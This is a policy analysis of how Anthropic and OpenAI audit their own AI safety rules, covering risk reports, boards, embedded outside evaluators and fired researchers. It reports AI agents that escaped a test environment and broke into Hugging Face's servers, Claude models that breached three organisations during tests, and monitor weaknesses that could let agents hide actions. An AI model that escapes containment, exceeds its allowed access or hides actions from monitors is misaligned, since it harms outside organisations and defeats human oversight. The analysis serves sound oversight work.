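Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the compliance officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, and they must send the board and the trust both the report and the internal criticism of it.

This gives critics a reasonable substitute for authority. An evaluator who thinks the report underrates a model, but fails to persuade the officer, can still take the objection to the directors. This works only if the directors receive the objection roughly as written. If the people who drafted the report summarise it, they could change "we did not test this" to "further testing would be valuable".

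The Alignment Stress Testing team's regular job is to try to show how Anthropic's evaluations and safeguards could fail, but it does not decide what to release. In 2024 it commented on the evaluations of Claude 3 Opus, noting that the tests might not have drawn out everything the model could do. Anthropic shared the comments with its board and summarised them for the US Department of Commerce. That October, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and said it had begun tracking such gaps. This change closely fits the team's criticism, but Anthropic did not credit the team with it, and the team's comments and Anthropic's acknowledgement may concern different tests.

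Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also contains a less conventional review, in which Claude comments on the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Claude may well notice flaws in the argument, but if it were misaligned, it would have every reason to approve of a chapter concluding that it was safe, so any assurance has to come from the faults Claude finds.

Fewer employees can now check a full Risk Report. Before version 3.4, everyone with regular clearance was to receive the unredacted text. Now Anthropic must give it to at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some material is so sensitive that it needs tighter control as the company grows. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but an engineer who runs the monitoring is probably best placed to spot a false statement about it, and may not be among those who receive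 the full text.

### What the trust gained in April 2026

Version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, allowed the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also required Anthropic to brief the trust regularly.

The trust can get an outside review by requesting one, even when the policy would not otherwise require it. Without a request, the policy requires outside review only when two conditions are both met. The Risk Report must cover a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version must leave out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the company's conclusions. The trust can declare by itself that the second condition is met, but the first depends on the company.

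Approving the reviewers matters at least as much, because a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. Under the policy, reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors may not have any financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. These rules are much stricter than those for the officer, since a co-founder can approve a Risk Report but owning one share in Anthropic would disqualify a reviewer from commenting on it.

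The trust's new powers mostly give it information. A review that it requests may be private. Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment, by which time people may have been using the models for months. The trust has a veto only when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. Both the board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report. The chief executive and the officer have some influence over whether the veto applies, since they approve the report's reasoning and can give that argument more or less weight.

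METR has carried out several reviews of this kind. In a 2025 pilot, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of the February 2026 Risk Report, which relied substantially on unpublished evidence such as internal test suites and a staff survey. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out of the public report.

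### The shortfalls of the first year

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy. It published four shortfalls and judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

| What the policy required | What happened | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | The latest round finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months and defined it more clearly |
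| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Staff used updated tasks without first changing the policy, which was ambiguous on the point | Removed the ambiguity |
| Serious attempts to draw out a model's abilities | Some tests lacked basic techniques | Began tracking the gaps |
| A safety margin for models trained with up to six times the effective computing power | Tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin | Noted in the new policy that its techniques could not predict the margin confidently |

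The missing techniques are probably the most serious of the four. They included best-of-N sampling, in which testers take the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Without them, testers may underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do, whereas running an evaluation three days late only delays the result.

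All four shortfalls were fairly easy to recognise, since a reviewer could find them by comparing the policy with a calendar and the test records. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking and for publishing the results, because nobody outside the company would have noticed a three-day delay. But a review of this kind would probably miss an executive who talked an evaluator out of an objection, or a favoured team that never asked for an exception. Such breaches leave few records, and the people who run a policy are poorly placed to discover that others have bypassed them.

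The process may now have fewer breaches to detect. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, replaced many specific requirements with goals and a duty to make a strong argument that risks are low. thezvi calls the result a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. That slightly overstates the change, since the company must still publish Risk Reports on schedule, notify the board and obtain the trust's approval of reviewers. An employee can report a missed deadline, but would struggle to show that a weak argument was a breach.

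### Learning or loosening

After the 2024 review, Anthropic changed the text of the policy in three of the four cases. The sympathetic reading is that the company had learned that a three-month interval pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and rushed tests are worse at finding dangerous abilities. Keeping a bad rule to look consistent would make a company less safe.

On the critical reading, the change was larger than necessary. A week's grace could have covered the three-day delay, but Anthropic doubled the interval to six months. Staff who see a rule relaxed after it was missed may also conclude that the next one is negotiable. Both readings seem partly right. Test quality was the right kind of reason for Anthropic to give, but the company did not show that good tests required a six-month interval.

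Version 3.0 raised the same question about a much larger promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new version dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others press on, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot show that the risk is contained. In PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Kaplan defends the change, saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

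In thezvi's view, Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and made it harder for others to trust AI companies' commitments, but he credits it for announcing the change in advance. The noncompliance process deals only with secret breaches of the rules, not open changes to them, so an employee who thinks a revision makes the company less safe has no breach to report. The board must approve revisions after consulting the trust, but the chief executive and the officer propose them, so the officer who has to make the company comply with a difficult rule can also propose an easier one.

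Much can depend on how the threshold for automated AI research is worded. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By version 3.4, either of two things would meet the threshold: models able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. For the second, Anthropic would have to observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI. Automation would also have to plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend would have to seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been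 far slower without AI. The company's reason is that it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define.

Four months later METR estimated, from internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. McCandlish responded that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

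If an employee had reported the same suspicion through the noncompliance process, the officer would have had to interpret the threshold, and given the wide range, could honestly have concluded that it had not yet been crossed. Crossing it would make outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted Risk Report on the model. This is a good case for the trust to use its right to request an outside review even if the threshold has not been crossed.

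### The July 2026 test incidents

Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four test break-ins in late July 2026. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, describes misconfigured tests dating back to April, about three months earlier.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes a letter from the company to Congress. The letter blamed the incidents on the misconfiguration and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals, but according to Calvin, Anthropic later walked this back. The original explanation may have been sincere, but it suited the company, since a badly configured test is easier to fix than a model with bad aims. A wrong setting also doesn't explain why nobody noticed what the models were doing. An independent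 unit would have asked who checked the settings and who was watching the logs, and would have had no reason to prefer one cause over another.

The noncompliance process might not have applied, because the Responsible Scaling Policy concerns catastrophic risks and a break-in at three organisations could be serious without breaching it. The August Risk Report, however, covers the isolation and monitoring of models during training and evaluation, so an employee who finds a test environment that doesn't match the report's description can now point to a specific discrepancy.

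### METR's team inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised in September 2026 to bring in what the company calls embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

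METR may publish what it finds about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions but can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work, even if they have their own projects with Anthropic.

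These terms followed a dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic was still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said its position appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

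The company has since set out three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is in the third, which gives evaluators similar publication rights and the same access as an employee. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is also in the early stages of working with Anthropic. So far, only METR's arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised.

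METR's earlier work suggests that this kind of access is useful. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Six people with standing access could also examine how the company grants exceptions, provided they ask for approval records as well as test results.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiner. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR takes no payment from AI companies, but METR does receive access to models and free use of them, and it needs both for its work. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the trust's power to approve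 reviewers covers Risk Reports but not embedded teams. METR would depend less on the executives it is assessing if the trust had a say in who is embedded and whether they can be removed.

The redactions may prove harder to settle. METR's November study of the pace of research was separate from the embedded work, but it drew on about 11 weeks of sensitive internal data. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown competitors how to go faster, increasing the risk that worried METR. The argument is serious, but it applies most strongly to the findings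 the public has most reason to want. If the trust read the unredacted text, it could at least judge whether each deletion was necessary.

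## OpenAI: advisory group, board committee and outside assessors

At OpenAI, three bodies share much of the work that Anthropic gives to one officer. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, advises on whether a model is safe enough to release. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

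None of these is strictly an audit unit. The advisory group comes closest, because it is supposed to check that staff follow the company's safety framework, but the executives it advises also choose its members.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three such capabilities: assisting with biological and chemical weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and one at the Critical threshold could create a danger with no precedent.

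Suppose a new coding model scores well on cyber evaluations. Staff summarise the results in a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group decides whether the model has reached the High threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group considers whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions, such as offering the model only to vetted customers. It is supposed to disrupt the company's plans as little as it safely can.

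The chief executive or designate can accept or reject the advisory group's recommendation, and can decide without waiting for it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decision on what the group recommends. Leadership could therefore remove a member who often argues for delay by not reappointing them when their term ends.

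The board committee can review decisions and require reports from executives. Under the framework, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but the framework does not mention this power. Such a power could matter if an executive approved a launch three days ahead against the advisory group's advice, because the committee might not have time to convene the full board.

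The committee would also have to know about the disagreement. OpenAI documents the group's advice and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but the framework does not require anyone to tell the committee when an executive rejects the advice. Notifying the committee each time would take almost no effort, and executives might think harder about rejecting advice if they knew a director would read about it.

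In the three lines model, the advisory group belongs to the second line. It advises on individual launches and also oversees whether the company follows the framework, so it is poorly placed to find weaknesses in its own advice. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but usually not a minor update, unless its capabilities have jumped unexpectedly. The group could decide differently on similar updates from two teams. The team whose model was ruled outside the framework would not have to produce a Capabilities Report, which would leave an auditor with little to compare. An audit unit should therefore ask for a list of the models that the group has ruled outside the framework, with the reason for each.

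Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI relies on the newer document as its published framework under SB 53, the state may find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

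### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents broke in to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The attack lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July.

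Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, cites OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

This is probably the most worrying fact about the incident for anyone judging OpenAI's oversight. Even a careful company can have a flaw in its containment, but its staff ought to notice when hundreds of its agents attack another company for more than two days.

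The framework holds research to different rules from products. It applies mainly to deployments, including the internal use of significant new agents, but OpenAI may choose to apply it to a model during development if it expects a severe risk. A model with High cyber capability needs security controls during development, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before external release and safeguards against its own misbehaviour only before large-scale internal deployment. It is unclear whether hundreds of agents in a test count as a large-scale internal deployment, and the advisory group would have had to decide.

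Some of this difference is justified. To find out what an attacker could get a model to do, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses a request on safety grounds. California treats removing protections during experiments as a sign of recklessness, but the framework prescribes it for tests of dangerous capabilities. The isolation of the test environment then has to make up for the missing safeguards, so it deserves at least as much checking as a product launch. The framework did not provide for that.

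It is also unclear who should have done the checking. The advisory group and the head of the safety organisation jointly oversee compliance with the framework, but the group's regular work starts with a report on a model about to be deployed. For models at the High threshold, internal and external assessors should regularly test the security controls, and on-call staff should monitor the security logs around the clock. The assessors' reports go to OpenAI's leadership, but the framework does not require a copy for the board committee. 11 July was a Saturday, and an internal audit team could have listed the test environment as a separate control and asked who read its alerts at weekends.

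METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, have since carried out two reviews. In the first, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so the findings are relevant to conditions around the time of the attack, but they do not show that the agents used any of these weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

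The second review dealt with the attack itself. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A review this short could describe what happened in the attack, but it could hardly establish who had approved the test environment or whether other research teams worked under stricter rules.

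### The rules for training since August 2026

In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Under new requirements described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), experiments running in less secure environments had to wait until staff moved them to better-isolated ones or upgraded the existing ones. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work until this was done.

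The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it).

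This rule is much easier to audit than a general duty to be careful, because each alert should leave a record of when it arrived, who dealt with it and when the work stopped. Suppose one research team dismisses 60% of its alerts as false alarms and another dismisses 20%, although both run similar experiments. An auditor could read a sample of alerts from both teams to find out whether the first was dismissing alerts too readily or just had noisier tests. The rule's main weakness is that the research team helps decide whether to pause its own experiment. If the three teams still disagree after half an hour, someone has to make the final decision, and those decisions are the most worth auditing.

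OpenAI varied its controls by risk, applying the strictest to Astra, then an upcoming model with strong cyber capabilities, and to other cyber-related work. It also moved safety and alignment research to the secure environments first, and gave a reason for doing so. This order is consistent with applying the rules evenly, as long as safety researchers have to meet the same standard as other teams before they restart.

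On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and on 1 September it classed the model as Critical. The framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but it was still rewriting the document in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the latest it has published.

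Many Astra experiments stopped in August, but those that met the new security requirements could continue. OpenAI followed its rule if those requirements amounted to the Critical standard, but it should arguably have stopped all the experiments if they were an interim measure. An audit unit could have found out which was the case by asking for the document that set the standard, its date and the name of the person who approved it.

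In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI went further than its earlier framework and proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though OpenAI treats this as an aspiration for now.

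By November, models had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also commits the company to training frontier models without live internet access and to monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. These changes bring the rules for research much closer to those for products. The company has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

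The board committee's role is less clear. OpenAI writes that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. But under the 2025 framework, the advisory group reviews every covered deployment. The new wording may be imprecise, or it may mean that research staff can pass some models through the early stages on their own. The rewritten framework should clarify which is meant.

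### California's complaint

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The state accuses them of misleading the public about safeguards, endangering people by testing dangerous models without enough oversight, and creating a public nuisance. The allegations are made on "information and belief", and no court has tested them.

The most relevant allegation for an audit unit is that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The California Attorney General does not identify the policies in the complaint's introduction. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If nobody saw the signs, the company needs better monitoring, but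 if somebody saw them and carried on, it needs to know who that was and what authority they had.

Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, since it could include both serious break-ins and agents that opened a web page they should not have. The state complains that it cannot get the details, and says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

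The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* includes OpenAI's earlier statements about the attack but no response from the company to the suit's specific claims. In them, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening controls on agents, isolating its test environments better and investing significantly more in ways to intervene quickly. In August it said its new measures reflected a wider tightening of standards, and that the attack was only one cause of that tightening. None of this establishes whether staff broke a policy before July.

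Even if California proves its claim, it will not have shown that OpenAI applied its policies unevenly. That would take evidence that OpenAI made some teams stop for a warning that others could disregard. The lawsuit could make an auditor's job harder, because a finding that a team ignored a policy may end up in court, and the company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write it down. The board committee should still insist on written findings, because otherwise the directors would be relying on the memory of the people under investigation.

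### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. About a week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety leadership. They warned that their dismissals were discouraging colleagues from speaking freely and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors.

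Their accounts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story. Korbak wrote that he was told orally, without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that he received nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang was accused of opening an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

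OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. The company says in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* that a thorough investigation found the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

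Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the two accounts are partly compatible. An employer can have a sound reason to dismiss a researcher for breaking a confidentiality rule and also be glad to lose someone inconvenient to managers. OpenAI may also be unable to publish the evidence without exposing private or confidential material. But the dispute shows how vulnerable someone in such a job is. Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, and anyone whose work consists of giving sensitive information to outsiders is always close to a breach of confidentiality. If the limits are vague, the employer can decide afterwards whether that person crossed them.

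OpenAI could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance, in writing, what a contact person may share, and by logging what that person shares. Both sides could refer to the log in a dispute. These steps would protect the company's secrets as well as the employee, because staff who know the limits are less likely to cross them by mistake.

The usual protections for internal auditors would not have helped the three researchers, because they were not auditors and the board's say over dismissals covers only the head of audit. The Safety and Security Committee could require executives to show it the evidence before they dismiss anyone who investigates incidents or works with outside assessors. The directors could examine material that OpenAI cannot publish, and colleagues would at least know that somebody outside management had looked at it. This requirement would be a burden if it covered the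 whole safety department, but probably few people hold these posts.

Without something of this kind, even a fair dismissal can weaken oversight. An engineer who has noticed a problem with a test environment may tell nobody, knowing that two people who helped investigate the July attack lost their jobs but not knowing what was in the investigators' file.

### The assessors OpenAI let in

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later OpenAI published the areas it wanted outsiders to assess and the principles they should follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors published them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, which criminals could exploit,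 but less obviously right for a finding that a manager ignored a rule, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, the day California sued. It linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord and named four organisations, each with its own task.

| Assessor | Task | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
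| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models and evaluations, transcripts of earlier runs and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training, and help to find and correct faults | Internal models and systems |

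Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and a longer assessment is planned for early 2027. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of the monitoring system, but have not yet settled its scope.

The assessors will see much that outsiders normally do not, including unreleased models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also mentions raw records of the models' step-by-step reasoning. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, which OpenAI decides whether to grant, and it will publish its requests and their outcomes. With Apollo Research, OpenAI may withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property.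 UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

Access to people is narrower. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo Research may interview, though Apollo may suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This rules out confidential tips, which are the most useful kind. An engineer could not tell Apollo that a team had switched off its monitoring without OpenAI first learning of the conversation. The engineer could still use OpenAI's internal process for raising concerns, but would then be relying on the company to investigate itself.

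What employees tell Apollo is also hard to publish. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can use such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is defensible because assessors could otherwise repeat an employee's mistaken remark as fact, but it suits technical claims better than claims about conduct. Apollo can test a model to check an engineer's claim about it, whereas a spoken instruction to ignore an alert may leave no evidence except the engineer's memory.

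Apollo and Transluce control their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, which may include the evidence for a conclusion. Both can tell readers when these removals have affected their work. This is an improvement on the monitoring review that METR and Redwood carried out in the summer. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

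The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, including the unpublished parts, and Transluce can bring it disputes over access or redactions. This gives the directors information that is independent of the executives' account, which they did not get under the 2025 framework. The value of this information depends on whether the directors ask questions about the unpublished findings, since nobody outside will be able to.

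The four assessors are not equally independent. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, apart from computing costs and equipment on site, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire may help make OpenAI's models safer, but somebody else should assess the result.

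Critics mostly object that OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has a say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, a claim OpenAI contests, but the terms the magazine describes largely match those the assessors have published.

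OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question. This is a fair defence of the programme as a set of technical studies, because METR probably does not need access to Slack to find out whether a training run made a model deceptive.

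It is a weaker defence if the purpose is to check the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model. Apollo therefore called for the same access as an employee. Seven weeks later it accepted less access and described the pilot as a first step.

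thezvi's objection goes further, because more access alone would not meet it. None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's monitoring records may reveal a missed alert, but they come from a single training run, so METR could not tell whether another team would have had to stop for the same alert. The assessment that Transluce plans for early 2027 may come a little closer, since OpenAI intends to show it how evaluation results inform decisions to release models. If that includes more than one release, Transluce could check whether similar results led to similar decisions.

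## What research on matrix organisations says about enforcing rules

When OpenAI's monitoring raises a serious alert, its safety, security and research teams have half an hour to show that it is a false alarm or pause the work. In a matrix organisation, a similar decision can fall to one employee whose two bosses disagree. An auditor checking whether a company applies its safety rules evenly has to find out which boss such employees follow.

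Much of the research on matrix organisations measures how well projects perform or how much strain staff feel. It is more useful for explaining why an employee might bend a rule than for showing whether companies bend rules more for some teams than others.

### Why companies give people two bosses

Suppose an AI developer has six product teams and nine people who can run cyber evaluations. In a matrix, the safety department employs the evaluators and lends them to the teams, so each evaluator has a functional manager in the safety department and a project manager in the product team. If all nine worked only within the safety department, they may hear about each product too late, while dividing them permanently among the teams would leave some with nothing to evaluate for months as other teams waited.

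Aerospace firms arrived at the same compromise. According to Stuckenbruck, they could afford to give a very large project its own staff, but many more of their projects were complex but not large. Sharing specialists was cheaper, and it kept people of the same discipline together, so the firms retained their know-how when a project ended.

A matrix deliberately sets pressure for speed against pressure for technical quality, and is meant to keep the two in balance. Katz and Allen (1981) argue in *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix* that these opposing pressures, which Stuckenbruck warned about, can benefit a company as long as neither dominates.

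In *Shifting gears to matrix*, the management consultant Martin (1981) advised companies to avoid a matrix structure unless they had scarce specialists, several equally important projects and constant conflict over priorities. He thought a full matrix needed at least two years to break even and staff who stayed in their jobs for four or five years on average. These are one consultant's estimates, but they suggest that a developer that reshuffles its teams every few months would get the conflict of a matrix without much of the benefit.

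### Following one rule through the matrix

Suppose the developer's safety framework requires a new cyber evaluation whenever a team substantially changes a model. One team has retrained its coding assistant to operate a computer more reliably and wants to release it in five days, but the evaluation takes eight days. The safety engineer assigned to the team has to say whether the change is substantial.

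In Martin's account, functional managers set and enforce technical standards, so the safety manager's interpretation should prevail. But the project manager knows exactly what the team changed and talks to the engineer every day. They may also sincerely believe that the retraining is a minor update.

Martin quotes a review of a NASA failure in which a similar label was a key factor. The Seasat satellite stopped working after about three months in orbit. Its designers had planned to save money by building it on a standard spacecraft body, and they kept calling the body standard after engineers at NASA and the contractor knew it had become unique. Because of the label, the programme kept testing and documentation to a minimum. Someone waived a test without proper approval, and project management never heard about important component failures. The part that failed was of a common type, but nobody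 had flown it in that application.

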